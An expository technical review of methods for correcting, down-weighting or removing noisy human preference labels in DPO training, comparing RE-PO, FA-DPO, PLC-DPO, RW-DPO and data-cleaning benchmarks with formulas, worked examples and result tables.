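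RE-PO fits the model and the reliabilities together by EM, the alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used. After calculating w for each label, it trains the language model on a soft label:

L = −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m)

This looks like conservative DPO, except that each label has its own target, which changes as the model and the reliabilities change. The force toward the recorded winner is w − p. When p is 0.1, the force is 0.21 for the annotator with reliability 0.8 and 0.58 for the one with reliability 0.95, compared with 0.90 under ordinary DPO.

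Both forces still point toward the recorded winner, even though the first label is probably wrong. The direction of optimisation flips only if η is below one half, although Cao and colleagues describe a low w as flipping it. If an annotator is better than chance, their vote is some evidence for the response they chose, so w is above p. For most annotators, RE-PO therefore greatly reduces the influence of a contradicted label without training the model on the reversed one, and the other pairs determine which response the model prefers.

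The other half of each round updates the reliabilities. With the posteriors held fixed, the part of the objective that involves one annotator is the sum over their labels of w log η + (1 − w) log(1 − η). Setting its derivative to zero gives

η = (sum of w over the annotator's labels) / (number of those labels)

An annotator's reliability is thus the average posterior of their labels. Recalculating this average over the whole dataset after every training step would be slow, so RE-PO moves each estimate part of the way toward the annotator's average in the current batch. In the main experiments, reliabilities start at 0.9 and move a tenth of the way at each update. If an annotator at 0.9 has one label in the batch and the model gives it a p of 0.1, the label's posterior w is 0.5 and the annotator's reliability falls to 0.86. Twenty labels with the same average would also lower it to 0.86, so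 individual labels can easily sway the estimates for annotators who appear rarely.

At the start of training, the model provides no evidence about whether a label is correct. It is normally an exact copy of the reference model, so every margin is zero, p is 0.5 and w equals η. The loss is then the same as conservative DPO with a flip rate of 1 − η, and the reliability estimates don't change because the average posterior equals the current estimate. The model's predictions can contradict particular labels only after it has learned something from the labels as a whole.

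Early errors can therefore reinforce themselves. If the model first learns a wrong pattern, it will assign high confidence to labels that fit the pattern and lower the estimated reliability of annotators whose labels don't. Cao and colleagues prove that the updates find the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct, but they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They did not see this happen with the instruction-tuned models they used.

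The starting reliability also affects the estimates. On MultiPref, the estimated reliabilities of the 227 annotators cluster near 1, with a tail of much lower values. Raising the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99 moves the cluster closer to 1 but does not remove the tail. RGPO's estimates for the same dataset averaged only 0.646. The two sets of estimates are not directly comparable, because reliability in RGPO also includes recognising ties, but the gap shows how much reliability depends on the model that defines it.

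Many datasets don't identify their annotators, so Cao and colleagues treat all the labels in them as the work of one virtual annotator, whose reliability is the average across the real ones. This loses the main advantage of the method. Suppose half the labels come from an annotator with a reliability of 0.95 and half from one with 0.65. The pooled reliability is 0.80, so any label with a p of 0.1 gets a posterior of 0.31. If the annotators were identified, the posterior would be 0.68 for a label from the better annotator and 0.17 for one from the other, so pooling would wrongly cast doubt on the first label and make the second look more reliable than it is.

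Even with a virtual annotator, the method can identify some labels that look clearly wrong. In one pair from Cao and colleagues' experiments, the prompt asks for the topic of a text about a Korean film and allows only a number from 1 to 14 as the answer. Both responses begin with the correct number, 13, but break the rule by adding an explanation. The rejected response stops there, while the chosen one also invents more texts and classifies them, sometimes wrongly. RE-PO gives this label a posterior of about 0.037. At a reliability of 0.9, that would mean the model gave the recorded preference a probability of about 0.4%. The researchers selected this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often labels with low posteriors are wrong.

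### A flip probability for each pair

RE-PO gives an annotator the same reliability on every pair, but someone who judges short answers well may make many mistakes on long technical ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), in which the flip probability depends on the content of the pair and not on who judged it.

FA-DPO models annotation as two stages. First, the annotator forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model. Then an outside influence, such as distraction or deliberate tampering, flips the label with probability ε_x, where x is the prompt and its two responses. The true preference is the one formed in the first stage, so a sincere judgement based on a misconception would count as true.

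The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label:

L = −log [ (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p) ]

This is the UDPO loss with a separate flip probability for each pair. FA-DPO does not need to calculate a posterior, but its loss implies the same posterior as RE-PO, with η = 1 − ε_x. The force toward the recorded winner is again w − p. If p is 0.1, a pair with a 5% flip probability has a posterior of 0.68 and a force of 0.58. At a flip probability of 40%, the posterior falls to 0.14 and the force to 0.04. At 50% the force is zero, and above that it changes sign, so training favours the response that the annotator rejected. Xu and colleagues point out that neither conservative nor robust DPO can correct a label in this way.

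A logistic regression estimates the flip probability:

ε_x = σ( ω · h(x) + ω₀ )

Here h(x) is a list of features of the pair, and ω and ω₀ are weights that the method learns. Xu and colleagues use three properties of the responses:

- **Length.** Long responses take more effort to compare, which may lead to more errors.
- **Log-probability under the model in training.** Text that the model finds improbable is often harder for people to understand.
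- **Implicit reward.** This is β log(π_θ/π_ref), the quantity whose difference between the two responses is the DPO margin. A small difference suggests a close choice.

For each property, h(x) contains the two responses' average and their absolute difference. Swapping the responses doesn't change these numbers, so ε_x describes how error-prone a kind of pair is, regardless of which response won. The label's direction affects the calculation only through p.

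This design cannot represent an error that favours one side. If annotators often choose the longer response when the shorter one is better, but rarely make the opposite mistake, a label favouring the longer response should be more suspect than one favouring the shorter. FA-DPO would give both labels the same flip probability. Qu and colleagues describe a more general model with two flip rates for each pair, one for each direction of the true preference. That model could express the difference, but it would require estimating more from the same single label.

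FA-DPO begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It then alternates between updating the regression that estimates the flip probabilities and updating the language model, holding each fixed for a number of batches while it updates the other. In a test with 20% planted flips, the trained models ranked 97–99% of clean test pairs correctly with the warm-up and 77–85% without it, depending on how many batches each update phase lasted.

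When the regression is updated, a pair pushes its flip probability up if p is below one half and down if p is above it, and has no effect at exactly one half. The regression thus learns on which kinds of pair the language model's preferences tend to differ from the labels, but a difference can mean that the model is wrong. If the model still judges long technical answers poorly, its preferences will differ from many correct labels on them. The regression will then assign those pairs high flip probabilities, and FA-DPO will discount labels that could have improved the model. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the regression converges to the correct weights if the language model's preferences are correct. In practice, the flip probabilities and the model's preferences each have to be estimated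 from an imperfect version of the other.

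## When should a label be reversed, neutralised or left alone?

A posterior leaves open what to do with a label. If 100 labels each have a posterior of 31%, as in the earlier example, reversing them all would correct about 69 flips and create about 31 new ones. Deleting the pairs would create no flips but would discard any useful information in them. PLC-DPO, published in August 2026, reverses a label when the model's margin for it is well below average. RW-DPO, published that October, treats most labels as fully reliable and acts only on those that clearly conflict with the model. Neither method requires annotator identities.

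### PLC-DPO: three possible states

Cho and colleagues assume every recorded label is in one of three hidden states. A clean label points the right way, a flipped label points the wrong way, and a tie gives no direction worth learning. Ties include pairs for which the model has too little evidence so far, so a pair's state can change during training.

The evidence about a pair is its DPO margin m. Margins change in scale as the model trains, so PLC-DPO standardises them:

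z = (m − μ) / s

Here μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins. In the default settings, each new batch contributes 2% to the estimates. Each state then gets a score:

- **Clean:** log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- **Flipped:** log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- **Tie:** log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

The π terms are prior weights for the three states. The temperatures τ_dir and τ_tie control how sharply the scores respond to z. A softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights that add up to 1.

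Suppose z is −1.5, the priors are equal and both temperatures are 1. The exponentials are 0.22 for clean, 4.48 for flipped and 0.22 for tie, so the weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05.

These weights combine three losses. The clean loss is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(m), and the flip loss is the same loss with the label reversed, −log σ(−m). The tie loss, log(1 + e^|m|), grows as the margin m moves away from zero in either direction, so minimising it pulls the margin toward zero.

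The margin determines both the weights and the losses. If gradients flowed through the weights, the model could reduce its total loss by moving a pair into a state with a smaller loss, without learning a better preference. PLC-DPO therefore stops these gradients by treating the weights as constants within each update, and recalculates them from the new margins before the next one.

Margins carry little information at the start of training, so PLC-DPO begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, which takes up 7% of training by default. A correction strength γ then rises from zero to a maximum of 0.85. A confidence gate C also limits the correction for each pair:

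C = [ (largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3) ]^κ

L = (1 − γC) L_DPO + γC L_PLC

L_PLC is the weighted sum of the three losses, and the setting κ controls how quickly the gate opens. The gate is 0 when the three states have equal weights and 1 when one state has all the weight. In the example, with κ = 1, the gate is (0.91 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.86.

Even a confident reversal in PLC-DPO is only partial. At full correction strength, the reversed label carries 67% of the total loss, the recorded label 30% and the tie term 3%. If the model ranks the pair the opposite way from the recorded label, the tie term pushes it in the same direction as that label, so the two together amount to a soft label of 33% for the recorded winner.

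Cho and colleagues call the weights routing signals. A flip weight of 0.91 means that the current margin supports reversing the label more than any other training action, not that the label has a 91% chance of being wrong. The weight also depends on the settings. With equal priors and the default temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, the same z of −1.5 gives a flip weight of 0.98.

### RW-DPO: full trust by default

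RW-DPO, the method introduced in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair its own reliability weight w, between 0 and 1. The probability of the recorded label is then:

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p) = ½ + (w − ½)g, where g = 2p − 1

As before, p is the probability the model gives to the recorded direction. The agreement g runs from −1 when p = 0, meaning the label is wrong according to the model, to 1 when p = 1, meaning it is right. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. At a weight of ½, the expression equals ½ whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no influence on training.

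FA-DPO uses the same expression, with a flip probability of 1 − w, but predicts that probability from features that many pairs share. RW-DPO estimates a separate w for each pair from a single label, which is too little evidence. If nothing restricted the weights, the best fit would set w to 0 for every label to which the model assigned a probability even slightly below one half.

RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for any weight below 1. With u = −log w, the penalty is

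λu − u²/(2a) when u is at most aλ, and aλ²/2 when u is larger.

The constants λ and a set the penalty's steepness and shape. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first as w falls, so for a mildly contradicted label the penalty for lowering the weight exceeds the benefit, and the weight stays at exactly 1. The slope then flattens, reaching zero at the saturation weight, w_sat = e^(−aλ). Lowering w below that point adds no further penalty, which makes a full reversal possible.

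Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. For the weights, RW-DPO divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, giving z, and sets g = tanh(z/2). Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the mean, so a negative z always means that the model contradicts the label. If g is zero or positive, the new weight is 1. If g is negative, RW-DPO replaces the penalty with a simpler curve that matches its slope at the current weight, which gives a closed-form update:

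k = max(0, λ + (1/a) log w_old)

w_new = min{ 1, k(1 − g) / [2|g|(1 + k)] }

Here k is the current slope of the penalty with respect to u. The user chooses a cut c, which sets λ = e^c − 1. On the first pass, every old weight is 1, so k = λ, and the update lowers a weight only if z is below −c. For those pairs it simplifies to:

w = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−|z|))

With c = 1 and z = −2, w = 0.632 / 0.865 = 0.73. Even a very large contradiction would leave the weight at 0.63 after one pass, so the first pass cannot reverse a label at this cut.

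Reversal takes repeated updates. Each fall in w reduces k, which lets the next update lower w further. Once w reaches the saturation weight, k is zero and the next update sets w to exactly 0. At c = 1, reversal is possible only if the saturation weight is above 0.224. If the saturation weight is 0.3 and z stays at −2, w falls from 0.73 to 0 in fewer than twenty updates. If the saturation weight is 0.005, w settles at about 0.71 and cannot fall below 0.61, however strong the contradiction.

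The paper's language-model experiments used c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, which keep every weight above about 0.54. RW-DPO therefore down-weighted suspicious labels but never reversed one. The paper justifies this as a conservative choice because margins separate flipped labels from correct ones less clearly in language models than in its simulations.

RW-DPO's w is a penalised estimate, not strictly a posterior. It also plays a different role from RE-PO's w, which is the probability that a label is correct given the model's margin. If a label's reliability before considering the margin were 0.73, and the model's log-odds were z = −2, the posterior from the previous section would be only 0.27, so a label with a weight of 0.73 can still be more likely wrong than right.

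### How readily each method reverses a label

The table shows how strongly each treatment pushes the margin toward the recorded winner. A negative number is a push toward the other response. The PLC-DPO row uses the weights from the example above, at full correction strength.

| Treatment | Model gives recorded winner 45% | Model gives recorded winner 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.55 | 0.90 |
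| PLC-DPO, flip weight 0.91 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| RW-DPO, w = 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| RW-DPO, w = 0 | −0.45 | −0.10 |

When the model gives the recorded winner only a 10% chance of being the better response, most of the benefit of correcting the label comes from removing ordinary DPO's push of 0.90 towards that response. Reversing the label adds a push of only 0.10 the other way, because the model already favours the other response. This added push is much larger when the model is nearly undecided, but that is also when its estimate provides the least evidence that the label is wrong, which is a reason for caution about reversing close calls.

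PLC-DPO can reverse labels that the model agrees with, because its z compares each pair with the average pair. Suppose the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −1.5 and gets a flip weight of 0.91, even though the model gives the recorded winner a 62% chance of being the preferred response. RW-DPO would leave this label at full weight. With equal priors, the most probable state is "flipped" for every pair whose margin is below the running average, however few of the labels are wrong. The gate does keep the correction small when z is close to zero.

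*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also found this difference in caution when it compared the methods on data with 10–30% planted flips. PLC-DPO placed 10–12% of its total loss weight on reversed labels, while RW-DPO reduced the weights by an average of 3–5%, though the two quantities are only roughly comparable. The paper also contrasts RW-DPO with *ROPO* (2024), a method that can discard a suspicious pair but cannot reverse it.

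Even a method that knew the true margin d of every pair could not always tell from one label whether it had been flipped. The paper proves that if correct and flipped labels were equally common, the best possible rule would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flip among n labels requires margins of about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs.

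The paper also proves that RW-DPO can find flipped labels above a certain margin, even when a fixed share of all labels is wrong. The proof assumes that margins are a linear function of known features and that the first fit points in roughly the right direction. It does not cover the language-model experiments, which updated weights batch by batch and did not allow reversals.

### What happens to ties

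Tied pairs can harm training even though neither label direction is wrong. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added pairs of nearly equal quality to translation and summarisation training data. Ordinary DPO then performed worse because it had to learn a winner for each pair. It also stayed closer to the reference model, as expected if the ideal margin for a tie is zero.

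They avoided the loss in performance by giving ties their own probability. In one version, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(m − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) σ(m − α) σ(−m − α)

Here m is the margin in favour of A. The researchers set α to log 3, so that two equal responses tie half the time. When m is 3, A wins 87% of the time, ties 11% and loses 2%. Training on a tie pulls the margin toward zero, and the pull weakens as the margin gets closer. However, this approach needs labelled ties, which a dataset lacks if its annotators were forced to choose.

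PLC-DPO has to infer ties from the margin. With equal priors, the tie weight never exceeds the weight of the leading direction. At z = 0 all three weights are one third, so the gate closes and the pair gets ordinary DPO. A larger prior for ties would change this, but Cho and colleagues do not report the priors they used.

In their results, the tie weight rises with ambiguity but stays small. On MultiPref, it averaged 8.1% when annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they were divided, and 10.0% when they most often called the pair a tie. In another test, the researchers built ties by pairing responses with equal quality scores, then applied a model trained on the original data to them. The tie weight averaged 9.4% for these ties and 8.4% for other pairs. The ties' clean weight was 71%.

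PLC-DPO can still neutralise a tie by partly keeping and partly reversing its label. If the average margin is one standard deviation above zero, a pair with a margin of zero has a z of −1. With both temperatures and κ at 1 and full correction strength, the recorded label then carries 48% of the loss, the reversed label 46% and the tie term 6%. The recorded and reversed labels nearly cancel, and the tie term is enough to hold the margin at zero. The running-routine pair, whose average margin is 0.0027, could be neutralised this way only if the typical margin were about one standard deviation above zero.

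The natural weight for a tie in RW-DPO is w = ½, but the update doesn't assign it to near-ties. The running-routine pair has a slightly positive margin, so its weight would stay at 1 and the model would train on the recorded choice at full weight. The update gives weights near ½ to strongly contradicted labels. Even a weight of exactly ½ would only remove the pair's influence, as deletion does, and would not pull its margin toward zero. The paper leaves ties for future work.

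When annotators have no preference between two responses, the effect of their labels depends on how they choose. Random choices tend to cancel out across similar pairs, but if annotators usually pick the longer response, the model will learn to prefer length. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* that ambiguous pairs can dominate training when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences, and their method filters out the most ambiguous ones.

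### When a model confirms its own mistakes

Both methods use the model's preferences to judge the labels it is trained on, so early errors can reinforce themselves, as in RE-PO. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes the same problem in networks that label their own training data, and calls overfitting to the wrong labels *confirmation bias*. Its remedies include soft labels and a minimum number of human-labeled examples in every batch.

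*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) applies a similar remedy to preferences. Its method learns from labeled pairs and from single responses that it classes as winning or losing by their estimated reward. It relies mainly on the labeled pairs early in training, when the rewards of winning and losing responses still overlap. A moving average keeps the threshold between the two classes stable.

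PLC-DPO and RW-DPO have no trusted labels, so, like FA-DPO, they warm up on the same noisy labels that they later correct. In RW-DPO, starting from an ordinary DPO fit also rules out the mirror-image solution, in which every preference is reversed. Stopping gradients does less to prevent self-confirmation, because a mistaken preference can still affect the weights at the next update.

Cho and colleagues checked for self-confirmation in two ways. In a run with 20% planted flips, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, and extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed how well the flip weights singled out the planted flips. So early mistakes do not seem to have determined later corrections, at least for random flips.

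They also compared PLC-DPO with a separately trained reward model on 8,000 held-out pairs. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. When a random label it disagreed with was compared with a random label it agreed with, PLC-DPO gave the first a higher flip weight 78% of the time. The flip weights therefore reflect more than errors specific to one model, but both models could share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the model in training and its frozen reference may make the same systematic errors.

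Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones because they can bias the warm-up. Random flips mostly weaken the pattern in the labels, whereas flips that depend on some feature of the responses can replace it with a different one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* notes that RW-DPO will then stay close to its misleading first fit, even if only a minority of labels are flipped.

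Its simulations illustrate the danger by making labels more likely to be flipped when an irrelevant feature has a high value. With 20% of labels flipped, the estimated preference direction was off by 0.38 radians for RW-DPO and 0.42 for ordinary DPO. With 40% flipped, both were off by about 1.02 radians, compared with 0.15 for a fit to the correct labels.

Qu and colleagues try a safeguard that does not depend on the recorded labels. They translate each prompt from English into Chinese and back, leave the responses unchanged, and check whether the model's preference stays the same. A small network learns to weight the training pairs to make the resulting model as consistent as possible between the two versions. This can expose preferences that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, but a model that always prefers the longer response would also pass the test.

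## Do models trained on corrected labels beat models trained without the disputed ones?

Models trained on corrected labels usually beat models trained on the original labels, but it is less clear that they beat models trained without the disputed pairs. In the largest direct comparison, removing suspicious pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels, although that comparison used cruder rules than the posteriors described above.

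Most of the experiments report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The judge is usually a language model or a reward model. If ties count as half a win, 50% means the models are equally good. Researchers choose different opponents and judges, so win rates from different papers cannot be compared directly.

### Gains over uncorrected labels

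*RLTHF* provides the simplest test of reversal. It ran DPO once on the original labels and once on the labels corrected by its reward model, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each resulting model with the model from before DPO. The reversals raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gain on HH-RLHF is clear but the one on TL;DR could be chance. *RLTHF* did not train a model without the contradicted pairs, so deleting them might have helped just as much.

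Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO, which softens each label according to its posterior, on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a language model judges a model's answers against a fixed set of reference answers, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. For Mistral-7B, that win rate was 28.5% with ordinary DPO, 29.7% when every label was softened equally, and 35.5% with RE-PO. For Llama-3-8B, the three rates were 40.8%, 41.3% and 44.1%. On MultiPref, which identifies its annotators, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

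PLC-DPO has the broadest set of results. Cho and colleagues combined four training datasets, three base models and up to seven test sets into 57 settings, and compared each method with ordinary DPO trained on the same data. PLC-DPO had the highest mean win rate, at 60.5%. The next highest, at 55.5%, was for a method they call rDPO. This may not be the robust DPO described earlier, because the paper they cite for it is about controlling response length. PLC-DPO's win rate varied widely between datasets, averaging 74.3% on one, 60.7% on another, and about 50% on the remaining two, where it was no better than DPO.

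*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tested the effect of increasing errors by randomly reversing a known share of 19,852 labels. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method for two passes through the data, and used a reward model to compare the results with ordinary DPO trained on the labels without these reversals. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

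| Method | No planted flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held steady while the other methods got worse, even though the researchers gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. The differences between PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are within the variation between runs. RW-DPO never reversed a label in this experiment, so down-weighting was enough to match PLC-DPO, which does reverse labels.

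The tests of FA-DPO and RGPO provide little evidence on whether correcting disputed labels works better than removing them. The FA-DPO test described earlier measured how well models rank pairs, not the quality of their answers, and RGPO's gains combine the effects of correcting labels and removing ties.

### Removing pairs compared with reversing them

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods of cleaning preference data in a benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Ten of the methods form five pairs. Both methods in a pair find suspicious comparisons in the same way, but one removes them and the other reverses their labels.

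Two of the matched pairs use a committee of six publicly available reward models. The majority rule flags a comparison when more than half the models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and the unanimous rule flags it when all six do. The other three pairs use GPT-4o's scores, the average margin of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, and a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response.

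For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred responses and then ran DPO. They measured the *win-tie rate*, the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the new model's answer at least as good as that of a model trained on the original data. They also measured the average score from a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the results for the majority rule.

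| Dataset | Score without cleaning | Removal: win-tie rate | Removal: score | Reversal: win-tie rate | Reversal: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 70.5% | 7.29 | 69.5% | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 65.0% | 4.25 | 63.5% | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 77.0% | 8.48 | 55.0% | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 75.0% | 6.83 | 49.5% | 5.46 |

Removing the disputed labels did better than reversing them on every dataset and both measures, though only slightly on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Over all five matched pairs and four datasets, removal did better on both measures in 12 of 20 comparisons, reversal did better on both in two, and the other six were mixed.

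In the two exceptions, reversing labels scored modestly higher than removing the pairs. On HH-RLHF, reversing the labels that the committee unanimously rejected scored 6.84, compared with 6.28 for removing those pairs. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence of an error than a majority, so more of these reversals were probably right. However, the unanimous rule gave mixed results on the other three datasets. The other exception was on UltraFeedback, where reversing the labels with the lowest margins scored 4.11, compared with 3.89 for removing the pairs. The score for reversal only matched the score without any cleaning.

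To find out why removal worked better, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rule had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, and reversing the label only makes the other poor answer preferred. Some flagged labels were correct, so reversing them created new errors.

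One method in the benchmark ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts that cover the most topics and tasks, as counted by an automatic tagger. It scored 6.72 on HH-RLHF, higher than four of the five removal methods. Part of the benefit of removal is therefore unrelated to wrong labels.

#### How far the result applies to posteriors

The benchmark tested only crude forms of reversal. Under the majority rule, a four-to-two vote reversed a label as completely as a unanimous vote did. The margin-based methods reversed a fixed share of the dataset, and Yeh and Li reported the best result among shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Wang and colleagues had found negative average margins on only about 25% of HH-RLHF pairs, so reversing 30% or 40% of that dataset would probably include many labels that were consistent with the reward models' scores. Methods based on a posterior can make a smaller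 correction when the evidence is weak.

Whether to reverse a label depends largely on how likely the reversal is to be right. As a rough guide, robust DPO's data requirement implies that a label with error rate ε carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a correct one. If 100 labels each have a 31% posterior probability of being correct, reversing them all leaves about 31 errors, and the reversed labels carry about as much information as 14 correct ones. At a posterior of 10%, they would carry as much as 64. Removing the labels instead of reversing them therefore loses little information at 31% but a good deal at 10%. Training can use this information only if the method allows for the remaining errors, which a hard reversal does not.

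Some details of the benchmark also call for caution:

- **Ties count as successes.** Two equally good models would have a win-tie rate above 50% whenever some answers tied. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the lowest margins had a win-tie rate of 68% even though the average score fell.
- **Reversal also affects the imitation stage.** After a reversal, the model first learns to imitate the response that the annotator rejected. A method that corrects labels only during DPO does not have this effect.
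- **Some results are erratic.** Every pair that the unanimous rule removes is also removed by the majority rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, though, the score was 6.32 with no removal, 3.27 with the smaller removal and 8.48 with the larger one. Differences between training runs may explain some of these jumps.

The PrefCleanBench results also conflict with those of *RLTHF* on the same dataset, HH-RLHF. Both studies used reward models trained on HH-RLHF and reversed labels that those models contradicted. This improved the model in *RLTHF* but lowered the average score in PrefCleanBench from 6.00 to 5.25. The imitation stage may explain the difference, since *RLTHF* compared both DPO models with the same starting model. The studies also used different base models and judges, so the cause is uncertain.

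Removing disputed pairs also raised scores in most tests with other training algorithms and base models. Yeh and Li repeated the majority-rule removal with eight training algorithms on the four datasets, and the average score rose in 30 of 32 cases. It rose on all four datasets with robust DPO, which already allows for noise, so removal can help even when the algorithm corrects for errors in the remaining pairs. With four other base models, the score rose in 11 of 16 cases, and three of the five exceptions were on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li did not repeat the reversals with these algorithms or base models.

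### Softer corrections compared with filtering

No study in this group trains separate models to compare reversing, softening and deleting the pairs that a posterior marks as doubtful. The nearest comparison is by Cho and colleagues, who ran both PLC-DPO and ROPO. ROPO down-weights or discards suspicious pairs but cannot reverse them. The table shows win rates against ordinary DPO trained on the same data. The rows with planted flips come from one 7-billion-parameter model and three test sets.

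| Training data | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| HH-Golden | 39.0 | 74.3 |
| Nectar | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| Nectar, 20% planted flips | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% planted flips | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% planted flips | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% planted flips | 68.7 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO were almost level on the data with planted flips, averaging 64.7% and 64.1% respectively. If reversing labels recovers information that filtering loses, PLC-DPO should have had its biggest advantage there. Its large lead comes from HH-Golden and Nectar, which probably contain few wrong labels. HH-Golden replaces the preferred responses in HH-RLHF with better ones, and Cho and colleagues chose Nectar as a comparatively clean dataset. ROPO's poor results on these two datasets suggest that filtering can do harm when there are few wrong labels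 to remove, or that ROPO's settings did not suit the data.

On the original HH-RLHF, whose label errors are natural, PLC-DPO averaged 56.5% and ROPO 53.1%. On UltraFeedback, which method scored higher depended on the test set. Over three runs, PLC-DPO scored higher than ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 (59.4% to 58.1%) and Vicuna (66.3% to 58.5%), but lower on UltraFeedback's own prompts (54.8% to 55.8%). Vicuna has only 80 prompts, and PLC-DPO's results on it had a standard deviation of 7 points between runs.

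Cho and colleagues also removed parts of PLC-DPO one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97 |
| Without the tie state | 57.56 |
| Down-weighting only | 53.42 |
| Without reversal | 51.62 |
| Without the warm-up and confidence gate | 48.93 |

Reversal clearly matters within PLC-DPO, but this does not show that it is better than deletion. Without reversal, the method can only keep or neutralise the label of a contradicted pair. Because the model already favours the other response, both options push it back towards the recorded winner, which deleting the pair would not do. The down-weighting version is closer to deletion, but Cho and colleagues say only that it reduces the weight of "uncertain" examples. A label that the model strongly contradicts may not count as uncertain, and could keep most of its weight.

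The averages also cover only four of the seven test sets. Cho and colleagues chose those four because the effects of the components were clearest there. The full method lost to ordinary DPO on two of the omitted sets, with win rates of 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF. Its average win rate for this model over all seven sets is about 54%.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) give a cleaner comparison because the true preferences are known. The researchers generated labels from a linear model, reversed 10–40% of them at random, and measured the error in each method's estimate, relative to the size of the true parameters. The average error was 0.63 for an ordinary fit, 0.41 for a method that discards the pairs it fits worst, and 0.38 for RW-DPO. Most of the improvement over the ordinary fit came from estimating the scale of the preferences more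 accurately. All three methods estimated the direction, which determines how responses are ranked, almost equally well.

RW-DPO could reverse labels in these simulations, but tuning on clean data mostly led it to down-weight them instead. The researchers explain that mistakenly reversing even a few correct labels hurt more than reversing flipped labels helped. This fits the earlier calculation that most of the benefit of correcting a strongly contradicted label comes from removing its push in the wrong direction, as deleting the label also does.

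### Why RE-PO's results differ between papers

In the RE-PO paper, Cao and colleagues found that the method raised the win rate against fixed reference answers by up to 7.0 points. In the PLC-DPO paper, Cho and colleagues compared RE-PO with ordinary DPO directly, and RE-PO won 49.2% of the time on average, slightly worse than DPO. The two figures use different scales, but only the first shows a clear improvement.

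The setting β, which scales the margin, may explain much of the difference. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.01 for a single pass through the data. If training has shifted the relative log-probability of the two responses by 20 toward or away from the recorded winner, the margin is only 0.2 or −0.2, and the model gives that winner a probability of 55% or 45%. At RE-PO's usual starting reliability of 0.9, the posterior probability that the label is correct is then 0.92 or 0.88. RE-PO therefore treats labels that the model supports and labels that it contradicts almost identically, much as conservative DPO would. A label would be rated more likely wrong than right only after a shift of about 220 away from the recorded winner. PLC-DPO avoids this problem by standardising the margins.

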